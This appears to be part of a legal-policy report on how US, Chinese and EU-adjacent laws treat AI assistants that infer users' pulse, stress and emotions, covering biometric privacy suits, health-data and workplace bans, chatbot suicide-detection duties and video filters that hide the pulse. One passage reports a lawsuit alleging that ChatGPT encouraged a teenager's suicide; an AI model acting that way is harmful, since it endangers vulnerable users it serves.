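Most assistants require an account, so their users differ from Zellmer in that the company already knows who they are. Meta also faces a suit over Messenger filters that add effects to a user's face. It argued that it neither stored biometric data nor used it to identify anyone. According to Nelson Mullins' *Meta's Bid to Dismiss Biometric Privacy Class Action Rejected*, an Illinois federal judge let the case proceed because Meta could plausibly match the scans to the names on users' accounts.

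### Voices: McDonald's and Meta

In 2020 Shannon Carpenter ordered food from an automated voice assistant at a McDonald's drive-through in Lombard, Illinois. He sued, alleging that the system measured customers' pitch, volume and accent and recognised people who came back. McDonald's replied that the software only worked out what customers wanted to order.

In January 2022, a federal judge let the main claim in *Carpenter v. McDonald's Corporation* proceed. He wrote that a feature such as pitch, volume or accent is not a voiceprint, because it cannot identify a person by itself. But he thought it plausible that the system combined such features into something that could. He added that collecting a voiceprint without consent breaks the law even if the company never uses it to identify anyone.

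McDonald's later moved for summary judgment, arguing that its system could recognise speech but not speakers. Carpenter dropped the case soon afterwards, in July 2023, according to *McDonald's obtains dismissal after moving for summary judgment on BIPA claims* (2023), an account by McDonald's lawyers, Jones Day. The timing suggests that the evidence favoured McDonald's, but there was again no ruling on the question.

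By this reasoning, a stress detector that uses only pitch and loudness looks safe. A detector that compares a user with her own earlier calls is riskier, because on a shared speaker it must first identify her, which requires a voiceprint under either reading.

In May 2026 a federal judge in California went further in *Delgado v. Meta*, a case brought by an Illinois woman who had used audio features on Facebook and Messenger. Meta argued that it held only recordings and had never used hers to identify her. The judge answered that "BIPA applies if it could", as quoted in Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*. She found enough evidence for a trial on whether Meta could identify the woman, including links to her account and systems for matching data to people, but declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

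This could cover almost any assistant that stores calls under a user's name. Meta reasonably objects that the voice hasn't identified anyone if the account reveals who is speaking. MLex's *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026) reports that Meta asked for permission to appeal immediately, arguing that a recording is not a voiceprint merely because a company could convert it into something that identifies the speaker. The better question is probably whether the company could identify the speaker by her voice without the name. Many large companies could, because speaker recognition software is widely available.

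Suits over newer tools are still at an early stage. In the *Fireflies.ai Complaint* (2025), Katelin Cruz alleges that an AI note-taker recorded her voice in an online meeting after another participant turned it on. The Ninth Circuit confirmed in the Zellmer case that people who never signed up can sue, although Zellmer lost. A visitor whose voice an assistant analyses in someone else's home could therefore have a claim. Users of the chatbot Grok have also sued, alleging that it collected biometric data from face photographs they uploaded for editing, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans*.

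### Scans that stay on the phone

A company can avoid much of this risk by leaving the scan on the user's device. Samsung phones group photographs by mapping the faces in them, and users sued because Samsung had not asked for a release. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit ruled for Samsung in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*. It held that a company collects or possesses biometric data only if it has some control over the data. Samsung's control of the software was not enough, and the users had not plausibly alleged that the face maps ever left their phones.

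An assistant therefore probably wouldn't need a release if it mapped the face and calculated the pulse on the phone, then sent only the pulse reading to its servers. This defence is much weaker if the company's servers receive the video and map the face. Deleting the scan quickly might not help, because the Ninth Circuit left open whether creating a scan and deleting it almost immediately counts as collecting it.

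BIPA also has exemptions for health care and finance. A glasses maker claimed the health exemption for a feature that showed customers how frames would look on their faces, but in July 2026 the Seventh Circuit refused to end the case on that ground. According to DiCello Levitt's *Seventh Circuit Revives Illinois Biometric Privacy Class Action Against Gunnar Optiks* (2026), written by the customers' lawyers, the court called the service "aesthetic, not medical". The court also suggested that a company must comply with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, to be exempt. Most wellness apps are not subject to HIPAA, so a pulse feature in a general assistant would probably not qualify. Financial institutions subject to federal privacy law are exempt altogether, so an Illinois bank could analyse its callers' anger, as Budapest Bank did, without breaking BIPA.

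### The four test uses

For an adult in Illinois whose video and voice go to the company's servers, the two readings probably give these results:

| Test use | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse reading on request | Release needed for mapping the face | Release needed only if the map could identify her |
| Shorter answers for a tired user | Release needed if software maps the eyelids; probably not for slow speech | The same test as for the pulse |
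| Softer tone for a frustrated user | Probably no release for pitch and loudness | No release, unless the assistant can recognise her voice |
| Offer timed to a stressed user | Release needed if the pulse comes from her face | The same test as for the pulse |

The closest decision on tiredness concerns AI cameras that monitor truck drivers. *Class BIPA Case Over Truck Driver Monitoring Products Survives Dismissal Motion* (Mealey's, 2024) reports that an Illinois federal judge let the case proceed because the supplier had not shown that its scans of drivers' faces were not identifiers.

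These results have little to do with how much each use could harm the user. The pulse reading she asked for is more likely to need a release than a change in the assistant's tone that she is never told about. A company that timed offers using only her voice might have no obligations to her under BIPA.

When the law does apply, the notice must state the specific purpose, so "to improve your experience" would be a risky description of a system that times offers by the user's stress. The ban on profit might also apply to such offers, since the company would earn money from a reading taken from the user's face. But the HireVue ruling makes that claim difficult, and the company could argue that it profits from the pulse, which is not an identifier, rather than from the face map.

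### Texas and Washington

Texas and Washington also have biometric privacy laws, but only the state attorney general can enforce them. The Texas law dates from 2009 and covers nearly the same list of identifiers as BIPA, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. According to Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), Meta paid the state $1.4 billion in 2024 to settle claims under the law, so a state can win large sums without private suits. But since January 2026 the law has exempted much of the data that companies process to develop or offer AI systems, unless the system's purpose is to identify a particular person. The Texas law therefore probably covers none of the four test uses. Washington's 2017 law is narrower still, because it covers only data used to identify a specific individual and excludes data generated from video or audio recordings. Washington also has a separate health data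 law, which is much more relevant to a pulse reading.

### Whether private suits help

Supporters of private lawsuits argue that they deter careless collection because people can sue even when a busy regulator overlooks a violation. The ACLU of Illinois and other groups sued Clearview AI, which had collected the faceprints of millions of Illinois residents without their knowledge. The 2022 settlement barred Clearview from selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide. Facebook paid its Illinois users $650 million over face recognition, and Meta later shut the system down in 2021, citing regulatory uncertainty as one reason.

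Critics reply that many suits punish missing paperwork. In a case that began in 2017, workers at the Speedway chain had not signed a release for a biometric system, and the company settled for $12.1 million. A lawyer at Duane Morris, which defends employers, called it a "got-you situation". An employer that forgot a form can owe the same $1,000 per person as a company that carelessly scanned strangers. The 2024 amendment weakens this objection, since a worker can no longer claim a separate violation for each scan.

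Even when the threat of a suit changes what a company does, a release might do little to protect users from physiological sensing. A company worried about BIPA can add a signature box when users create their accounts, or move the face map onto the phone. Either way, it can keep reading pulse and stress, and BIPA does not stop it from using the results to decide what the assistant does next.

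## Washington's health data law and California's workplace ban

Illinois law protects measurements that can identify a person, so a company may be able to read someone's mood in secret without breaking it. Washington and California have passed laws that apply to the reading itself. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information but excludes people acting in an employment context. California's AB 1883 protects only employees, by banning employers from using AI to recognise their emotions.

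### Pulse as health data in Washington

HIPAA covers most doctors, hospitals and insurers but few apps. The Washington State Legislature passed the *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) to fill that gap, and the act's main duties have applied to companies of every size since mid-2024. It defines consumer health data as personal information that "identifies the consumer's past, present, or future physical or mental health status". Its examples include bodily functions, vital signs, symptoms and measurements of them.

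Pulse is a vital sign, so the Act directly covers a heart rate that an assistant estimates from video and links to a user. The Act applies whether or not the software mapped her face in a way that could identify her, though that might matter in Illinois. Pupil size is a less obvious case, but it is arguably a measurement of a bodily function.

The Act also covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* (2025), from the Washington State Attorney General's Office, gives examples. A record of a toilet paper purchase is not health data, but digestion or perspiration data collected by a tracking app is. So is the "pregnancy prediction score" that a retailer gave shoppers based on their purchases. By the same reasoning, a recording of a flat voice becomes health data when the company infers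 depression from it, not merely because someone could.

Emotions are harder to classify because the Act's examples do not include mood or stress. Frustration with a slow website is weak evidence of a person's mental health. A stress score based on pulse probably counts as health data because it comes from a vital sign. Whether a score based only on the voice counts may depend largely on how the company uses it. A company that sells the score as a wellbeing feature would struggle to argue that it is unrelated to health.

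The Act could reach much further through its definition of biometric data, which it treats as a kind of health data. That definition includes face images and voice recordings from which software could extract an identifying template, if the data, alone or combined with other data, identifies the person. A call stored under a user's name meets this definition even if the company never makes a voiceprint, so a literal reading would make almost every recorded call health data. A company would reply that the main definition still requires information about health status, and that a request for a recipe, for example, reveals none.

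### What a user's request covers

A company may collect health data only with the user's consent or as far as necessary to provide something the user has asked for. "Collect" includes inferring data and processing it in any manner. Unlike European law, the Act has no general exception for a company's legitimate interests.

When a user asks for a pulse reading, Washington's law doesn't require separate consent, whereas the GDPR probably requires explicit consent if the reading is health data. In Washington, the request covers only the processing the company needs to answer it. Later using the reading to choose when to show an offer is further processing and needs consent.

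The user must give specific consent before the company collects anything. The request must state what data the company will collect, the specific ways it will use the data, who will receive it and how to withdraw consent. Accepting general terms of use or closing a pop-up does not count as consent. To time offers by stress, a company would have to ask something like "May we estimate your stress from your pulse and show you offers when it is high?", and few users would agree. By contrast, the EU AI Act's notice on emotion recognition does not have to mention the offers.

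The exception for requested services applies only to the person who made the request. If a user asks for her pulse while a friend sits beside her, and the software estimates a pulse for every face in the picture, the company needs the friend's consent.

To sell a person's health data, a company needs a separate authorisation signed by that person. The authorisation must name the buyer, and it expires after a year. The company cannot make its service depend on the signature. A company that uses stress readings to time its own offers is not selling them, so this rule would not apply to the fourth test use. It would apply if the company sold an advertiser a list of stressed users. If the advertiser paid to reach stressed users but never learned who they were, there would probably be no sale, although the company would still need consent to take the readings.

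Users can also ask for a copy of their health data and have it deleted. The company normally has 45 days to comply, but up to six months to delete data from backups.

### Lawsuits in Washington

A violation of the My Health My Data Act automatically counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under Washington's Consumer Protection Act. The state attorney general can seek up to $7,500 per violation, according to *Understanding the Washington My Health My Data Act (MHMDA)*, a guide by Usercentrics, which sells consent software. Individuals can also sue, but they must prove that the violation injured their business or property. If they win, they recover their actual losses and legal costs, and a court can triple the damages, up to $25,000.

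Private suits are much harder than in Illinois because plaintiffs must prove a financial injury, which Illinois does not require. A user whose assistant secretly judged her to be tired would have trouble putting a dollar value on the harm. If she bought an upgrade after an offer timed to her tiredness, she could point to the money she spent, but she would have to show that the secret reading caused the purchase.

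No court had ruled on the Act's main terms by November 2026. The first suit, Keller Rohrback's *Class Action Complaint* (2025), accused Amazon of collecting location data through advertising software in other companies' apps. According to Orrick's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington's My Health My Data Act* (2025), the plaintiff argued that her data had monetary value, so taking it deprived her of property. The plaintiffs dropped the claims in May 2025, before a judge ruled on that argument.

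A second suit followed in November 2025 against Uncle Ike's, a Seattle cannabis retailer, over tracking tools that allegedly sent details of customers' purchases to Google. These plaintiffs also say their information has lost value. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Cannabis Retailer Sued Under My Health My Data Act* notes that it is unclear whether the court will accept this as a financial injury. If it does, users of an assistant could make the same claim about their pulse readings.

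The attorney general does not have to prove such an injury and may be the more likely enforcer. In its first data privacy report, published in August 2026, the office criticised weak consent and the reuse of data for unrelated purposes. WilmerHale's *Washington Attorney General Publishes First Data Privacy Report* (2026) predicts that the office will use its existing powers while lawmakers consider a general privacy law, which they have repeatedly failed to pass since 2019.

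### California's ban at work

California's secretary of state filed AB 1883 as a new law on 30 September 2026. It should take effect on 1 January 2027, which *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* gives as the usual date for new laws. It covers private employers and state and local government. The law bans employers from using an AI-based surveillance tool on employees to recognise, infer or predict someone's emotional state, or to collect neural data (CalMatters, *AB 1883*, 2026).

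A "workplace surveillance tool" can be any system that collects employees' data or communications other than through direct observation by a person. An office assistant that records calls would qualify, and so would software that guesses employees' moods from typed messages, which the EU workplace ban doesn't cover.

In other ways the ban is narrow. It protects current employees, so it does not appear to cover job applicants, such as those whose video interviews HireVue's software scored. As under the EU ban, a call centre can still analyse its customers' emotions but not its employees'.

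It is also unclear when an employer uses a tool "for" recognising emotions. Suppose a company gives its staff a general assistant to help with spreadsheets, and the assistant softens its tone when someone sounds annoyed. The employer is probably breaking the law if it turned that feature on. If the assistant's maker built it in without telling anyone, the employer could argue that it only wanted help with spreadsheets. An employee who is about to give a presentation and asks the assistant whether she sounds nervous is using the tool herself.

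### Whether a camera collects neural data

AB 1883 defines neural data as information generated by measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system, "and that is not inferred from nonneural information". Under this definition, a brain-wave headset collects neural data but a camera almost certainly does not, even though the autonomic nerves that control the pupil and influence the heart are part of the peripheral nervous system.

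A camera pulse reading measures blood in the skin, and the heart can beat without signals from the nerves. Software that estimates nerve activity from heart rate variability infers it from the movement of blood, which is not neural information.

The argument for including pupil size as neural data is stronger, because nerves largely control the muscles of the iris. But the camera records the pupil's edge, not the nerves. If measuring a muscle's movement were enough, a keyboard would collect neural data every time someone typed, and the exclusion for inferred data would exclude little.

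An employer can therefore probably collect pulse and pupil readings without breaking the rule on neural data. Using AI to infer from them that an employee is anxious or angry would break the rule on emotional states. The law does not define "emotional state", so an employer might call its result "alertness" or "cognitive load" instead. A court would have to decide whether that differs in substance from emotion, a problem that also arises under the EU definition.

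### Exceptions, penalties and the lost right to sue

The final law is much narrower than the original bill. The California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), which analyzes the May version, describes bans on drawing inferences from how employees walk and on inferring that they were taking part in legally protected activity. The legislature later removed both bans.

The safety exception may have become broader. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version allowed tools that ensure safety only if they did not use AI to infer emotions. Under the final text, which drops that condition, the section does not prohibit using a tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. An employer could read this as permission to detect anger in bus drivers for safety. Employees could reply that an exception this broad would defeat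 the law, since almost any employer can describe monitoring as a safety measure.

Aircraft developers and companies working on defence, space or national security are separately exempt, but only when they reasonably need the tool to comply with federal law or a binding federal contract.

The penalty is up to $500 for each violation. The law does not specify whether secretly analysing one employee's voice every day is one violation or many. For an employer with 200 staff, the maximum would be $100,000 if each employee counted as one violation, or $25 million if each of 250 working days counted separately for each employee. Illinois had a similar dispute over repeated scans until its legislature limited the damages.

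The state's labor commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the ban. An earlier version would have let employees sue, but the bill's author removed that right in the Senate Appropriations Committee, according to the *Bill Tracker* of the California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill. One clause of the final text still lists "an employee" among those who may recover a penalty. It may be left over from the earlier draft, or it may let employees receive money when the commissioner handles their complaint. Employees might also try California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets them sue on the state's behalf over many breaches of the Labor Code, though AB 1883 does not mention it.

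### California's rules for consumers

Outside work, Californians rely mainly on the California Consumer Privacy Act, which applies to larger companies and those that handle a lot of personal data. The act treats an inference as personal information when a company uses it to build a profile of someone's characteristics, including psychological trends and attitudes. In 2022 the state attorney general concluded that companies must disclose such inferences when people ask for their data. A user could therefore ask whether an assistant's maker has recorded her as easily stressed.

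The Act gives extra protection to sensitive information, such as data about health, neural data, and biometric data used to identify someone. A pulse reading probably counts as health data. A frustration score based on a face or voice is probably not sensitive unless it reveals something about health or the company also identifies the person biometrically. Even for sensitive data, the Act mostly gives people a right to limit its use, whereas Washington requires the company to ask first. Unless they get consent, California companies may use data only in ways people would reasonably expect or for another compatible purpose. As under the GDPR, a secret pulse reading during an ordinary video call would probably fail this test.

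California regulations in force since January 2026 require companies to complete a risk assessment before using personal information to train emotion recognition systems, but do not ban the systems. The governor vetoed AB 1542, a bill on sensitive data, in 2026. The attorney general and the state's privacy agency enforce the consumer privacy law, and people cannot sue over most violations.

### The four test uses

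The table applies Washington's law to an adult at home and AB 1883 to an employee whose employer has chosen to turn the feature on:

| Test use | Washington, at home | California, at work |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse reading on request | Lawful without further consent, but only for answering her | Probably allowed |
| Shorter answers for a tired user | Consent probably needed if tiredness counts as a symptom | Probably allowed, since tiredness is a physical state |
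| Softer tone for a frustrated user | Consent probably not needed, unless the recording itself is health data | Banned |
| Offer timed to a stressed user | Consent needed, since the stress score uses her pulse | Banned if stress is an emotional state |

An employer would be more likely to use the same software to time requests than sales. For example, it could ask for overtime when an employee seemed too tired or anxious to refuse. AB 1883 would ban employers from using the software to detect anxiety, but perhaps not tiredness.

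Washington's law controls how a company uses a reading once it counts as health data, so it deals with the timed offer better than the Illinois law does, but it does less about the softer tone. If stress is an emotion, California's ban treats the two alike, even though the softer tone may be meant kindly and the timed offer serves only the company.

### Federal limits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A company could break the ban on deception by advertising, without good evidence, that its assistant can detect stress, or by secretly taking readings after promising not to. In 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, which makes face recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product had no racial or gender bias. A company that advertised its pulse readings as equally accurate for every skin tone would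 face similar questions about its evidence.

A practice is unfair under the FTC Act if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC has long held that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so the rule fits the timed offer better than the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation does. But the FTC would have to discover the practice and prove that the timing hurt people, and individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act.

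The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It obtains an order, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Health apps are a partial exception, because a separate rule requires many of them to notify users when they disclose health data without permission. In 2023, the FTC used that rule against the prescription discount service GoodRx, which agreed to pay $1.5 million.

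Federal law could also weaken the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and no general federal pre-emption of state AI laws appears to have taken effect. Such pre-emption would threaten AB 1883 more than Washington's law, because AB 1883 applies only to tools that use AI, while Washington's law protects health data whatever technology a company uses.

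## Rules that require chatbots to notice distress

The laws described so far mostly discourage companies from inferring how a user feels, but a newer group requires chatbots to recognise users who may be in danger. Families who say that chatbots harmed their children campaigned for some of these laws. They include the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide in 2025. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. Nearly a dozen US states now require companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help, according to Hanson's *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. China's rules cover more kinds of danger.

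### China: from assessing emotions to identifying risks

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality. Article 11 required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, while protecting privacy, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, a human had to take over the conversation.

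Five agencies issued the final Measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The agencies dropped the human takeover and the general duty to assess emotions. The remaining duty is in Article 13, which シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation, sets out. Providers must promptly identify safety risks that users face, while protecting their privacy and personal information. The response depends on what they find:

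- If a user shows extreme emotions, the service must produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help.
- If a user clearly faces or has suffered a major financial loss, or clearly shows a danger to life or health such as suicide or self-harm, the provider must step in with help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

*China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls the duty in Article 13 "mandatory emotional distress detection", but the article does not name any signals. The Measures cover services that work through text, images, audio or video, so a regulator could expect a voice service to check users' voices for distress. A provider could reply that it must calm users only once it discovers extreme emotions, and that it found none in their words. But providers must also report to regulators on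 how they identify users in extreme situations, so a company that ignored the voice might have to explain why. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, describe the duty as a minimum responsibility to recognise and respond to risk, which suggests that checking words may be enough.

No clause limits the use of distress readings to protecting users, although several general bans come close. Providers may not encourage emotional dependence by excessively catering to users, or use emotional manipulation to lead them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Unlike the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation, the ban on emotional manipulation does not require the harm to be significant. Providers also need users' separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from conversations, unless another law provides otherwise.

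The Measures exclude work assistants, question-answering services and customer service bots that do not offer continuing emotional interaction. They probably do not reach foreign providers either, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, even when someone's life or health has been harmed.

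### California: what the user expresses

American laws are narrower. In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, which compares the two countries using the Chinese draft, 辛 (2026) argues that US law leaves the relationship with a chatbot to the user's choice and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide.

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (SB 243, 2025) has applied since January 2026. It bars operators from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". A chatbot cannot make this referral without some way of detecting such statements, though the law mentions detection only in its reporting rules. From July 2027, those rules require operators to report each year how many referrals they made and how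 they detect suicidal ideation, without including personal information.

Operators can probably satisfy this duty by analysing only users' words, because a trembling voice may express fear or grief but not a thought of suicide. The best counterargument is that operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation, so a plaintiff could argue that a voice service should analyse the voice too. But Hanson knows of no highly accurate, scalable method for predicting suicide or self-harm outside clinical settings, so it would be hard to show that the evidence favours analysing tone.

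SB 243 does not limit what a company does with the detected state. If an operator flagged an adult as suicidal, other laws, such as California's consumer privacy act, would determine whether it could use the flag to keep the person talking. For children, Adam's Law, which the governor signed in September, fills part of this gap from July 2027 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Operators may not use personal information from children's chats to target advertisements at them, though they may use an interest in a product that the child has expressed in that session. They may use children's data only for listed purposes, such as providing a service the child requested.

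Adam's Law also requires more than a referral when an operator determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm. The operator must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would risk serious harm to the child, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Although the law limits the commercial use of a child's distress, it also requires the operator to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years afterwards.

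### New York: a duty and a ban

Article 47 of New York's General Business Law requires AI companions to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm "expressed by a user", and then to refer the user to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). An operator that fails to comply risks a penalty of up to $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. A later New York law, S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, does not require chatbots to detect anything.

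The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) defines "emotional recognition algorithms" to include voice emotion AI and the analysis of physiological signals in video, so the legislators clearly knew about bodily signals. But the term appears only in the description of what an AI companion may be built from. The detection duty does not mention such algorithms, which is good evidence that a companion can comply by analysing words.

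S9051B takes effect on 1 January 2027 and restricts what chatbots may do with users under 18. Operators must apply the restrictions to any user they have not established to be an adult. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature, two of which matter most here. A chatbot may not ask unprompted questions about a minor's emotions, or produce content about them beyond a direct response to the minor's prompt. It also may not use information about the minor's health or wellbeing from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

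S9051B leaves Article 47 in force, so a companion must still refer a suicidal child to help. But a system counts as a companion under Article 47 only if it remembers earlier interactions, sustains a dialogue about personal matters and asks unprompted questions about emotions, and S9051B forbids asking minors such questions. A company that removed the questions from its version for children could therefore argue that this version was no longer a companion and needed no detection protocol. A court might well reject this result as perverse.

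General assistants face a simpler problem. S9051B covers almost any generative AI system that holds an adaptive conversation, except tools that cannot respond outside a narrow purpose. Many of these systems are not companions under Article 47. Suppose a 15-year-old cries while asking one of these assistants for help with algebra. The assistant has no duty to notice, and asking whether she is all right may violate S9051B. Its maker could reasonably argue that her prompt was the whole recording, including the crying, and that the question was a direct response, but S9051B does not define "prompt".

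The restriction on memory could also prevent an assistant from comparing a child's voice with her usual voice, if the record of her usual voice counts as information about her wellbeing. A similar rule in Adam's Law turns off memory of past conversations by default but exempts information needed to keep the child safe. S9051B has no such exemption. Brinsa gives the Future of Privacy Forum's example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy to a chatbot and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot may be unable to use the earlier conversation to warn the child.

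### The four test uses

These laws barely restrict the four test uses for adults in the United States. The table therefore covers an adult using a companion service in China and children in the two states, once the new rules apply:

| Test use | China, adult | California, child | New York, child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse reading on request | Allowed | Allowed if the assistant does not attempt a diagnosis | Allowed, but not a comparison with earlier sessions |
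| Shorter answers for a tired user | Allowed | Unclear whether this is part of the requested service | Probably allowed if the assistant does not mention it |
| Softer tone for a frustrated user | Allowed | Unclear, for the same reason | Probably allowed if the assistant does not mention feelings |
| Offer timed to a stressed user | Banned if it manipulates the user into a harmful decision | Banned if it is an advertisement targeted with data from the chat | Not clearly banned |

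New York's S9051B mostly restricts what a chatbot tells or asks a child, so it might prohibit an assistant from saying "You sound upset" but allow it to silently time an offer to moments when the child is stressed. The attorney general can ban more features by regulation and could close this gap.

### Three ways to reconcile detection with limits on sensing

The conflict between the two groups of laws is limited because the bans on emotion recognition mainly cover workplaces and schools, while the detection laws generally exempt tools that businesses use internally. Both groups can apply to chatbots used at home. In the EU, a voice companion that listened for distress would be a high-risk emotion recognition system. In Washington State, which has both a chatbot law and a health data law, Hanson points out that a conclusion about a user's mental state counts as protected health data.

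A company can reasonably defend an inference that a statute requires it to make, but that defence does not extend to anything further. If "expresses" refers only to words, a company that also analyses the voice does so by choice and has to satisfy the privacy laws without relying on the detection law.

A woman on a voice call might ask her assistant, in calm, practical sentences, to help word an email to her landlord while she is crying.

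If the law limited detection to text, the assistant would write the email and miss her distress. The limit would protect her privacy, and anyone could check the transcript to see what triggered a referral. Ignoring tone would also lose less than one might expect, since tone added little to words in the recordings of Koch and colleagues. But people do not always put their distress into words, and the assistant could respond only if she mentioned hers.

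With a safety exception, the assistant could analyse her voice despite a general limit on emotion recognition, notice the crying and ask if she was all right. The EU's workplace ban and California's AB 1883 already have exceptions of this kind. But a company has to listen to everyone to find the few who need help, so an exception for emergencies can become permission for constant monitoring. The GDPR partly guards against this, because its exemption for protecting someone's vital interests covers health data only when the person is unable to consent, and so would not justify screening every caller. A safety exception alone also does not prevent the company from later using the same reading to sell her something.

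The third approach would allow the company to detect distress from her voice but use the result only to protect her. The assistant could ask how she was and offer a helpline, after which the company would have to delete the reading. The company could not save it to her profile or use it to time an offer or prolong the call. S9051B already has a similar rule for age checks, under which companies may use the information only to determine the user's age and must delete it immediately afterwards, subject to narrow exceptions. A rule like this for distress would suit the crying user best, because it would let the assistant respond to her without giving the company new data to exploit commercially.

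Such a rule would be hard to enforce if it referred only to the company's purpose. A warm reply to a crying user may comfort her and also keep her online for another hour, and the company could describe either effect as the aim. Compliance would be easier to check if the rule limited the chatbot to listed actions, namely asking about the distress, offering a helpline, or connecting the user to a person. The rule would also be easier to follow if a separate program detected the distress and could only trigger one of those actions. The Chinese draft came close to this design by requiring preset reply templates for high-risk situations, but the final Measures omit that requirement.

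### False alarms and missed cases

Text detectors also miss some people in distress. Hanson describes pilot studies in which language models recognised explicit statements of suicidal intent but were inconsistent with vaguer ones. When a user wrote that they had been wondering about death lately but had not thought about how or when, one model treated the message as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. The user's voice might have supplied the missing context. The models that Bartelds and colleagues tested could detect crying when asked about it, so an assistant could probably detect obvious cases like the woman with the email.

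But the voice studies described earlier measured stress, mood and acted emotion, not suicide risk. Someone in danger may also sound calm or flat, as students often did on bad days in their voice journals, and a company relying on a detector tuned to agitation would wrongly conclude that the person was safe. Better analysis of words would fix the failure with the vague statement without new sensing, so a company should probably try that first.

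False alarms are the main argument against using bodily signals to detect crises. Crises are much rarer than ordinary stress, so the base-rate problem from the section on the voice becomes far worse. If one call in 1,000 involved a crisis, and the detector was right 80% of the time, only one in 250 of its flags would be correct. People might also speak less openly if they knew an assistant was listening for signs of crisis.

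The harm from a false alarm depends on what the assistant does next. Asking "Are you all right?" unnecessarily takes a few seconds and may embarrass the user, but an unnecessary message to a parent could reveal a secret or put a child in danger at home, a risk that Adam's Law recognises. It therefore makes sense to let a weak signal such as a shaking voice trigger only a question, and to require clear words from the user before the assistant contacts anyone else. The Chinese Measures grade their responses similarly.

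Regulators will have little evidence for judging whether these rules work. The annual reports California requires will count referrals, but they don't have to show how many were mistaken or how many people in danger received none. A company with an oversensitive detector and a company with many suicidal users could report the same number.

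## Removing the signals before the assistant receives them

Most of the laws described so far let the company collect recordings that contain the user's pulse and tone of voice, but limit what it may do with them. Engineers could instead remove these signals on the user's device. The assistant then could not time an offer to the user's pulse, and regulators would not have to check whether the company kept a promise about how it uses the signals.

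### Hiding the pulse in a video

A heartbeat changes the brightness of the skin by less than 1%, so software can alter the pulse in a video without any visible difference. The simplest method is to smooth out these brightness changes. Bhutani, Elgendi and Menon (2025), in *Preserving privacy and video quality through remote physiological signal removal*, tried eleven lightweight filters on videos of six people. Blurring each frame hardly affected the heart rate readings, because pulse software averages the skin anyway. Replacing each pixel with its average over the last 20 frames worked best. At 25 frames per second, this average covers 0.8 seconds, or one beat at a pulse of 75 beats per minute, so the lighter and darker parts of the beat cancel out. At 60 beats per minute, about a quarter of the signal would survive.

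With this filter, heart-rate readings were off by about 22 beats per minute on average, compared with 5 to 17 for the unedited videos, some of which showed people exercising. But the filter's averaging also blurs moving lips and heads, and it ran at only 11 frames per second on a laptop.

Another method covers the real pulse with a false one. *Balancing cardiac privacy with quality in video recordings* (Elgendi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests a filter that does this on the same six people. It raises and lowers the green in the forehead and cheeks at an invented heart rate, by at most 2 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. When people sat still, the error of most pulse-reading methods rose from about 2 beats per minute to 49. The real pulse is still in the video, so a company that knew about the filter could look for a second rhythm under the suspiciously regular one, or use the red and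 blue channels, which the filter does not change.

Older methods edit the pulse signal directly. PulseEdit (2022) compares the colour changes in the face with those of a chosen pulse and adds the difference to the video. According to the 2023 survey *Visual Content Privacy Protection*, PulseEdit is too slow for live video and protects poorly against neural networks that read the pulse. Privacy-Phys, which uses a neural network to work out the edits, is faster and more effective.

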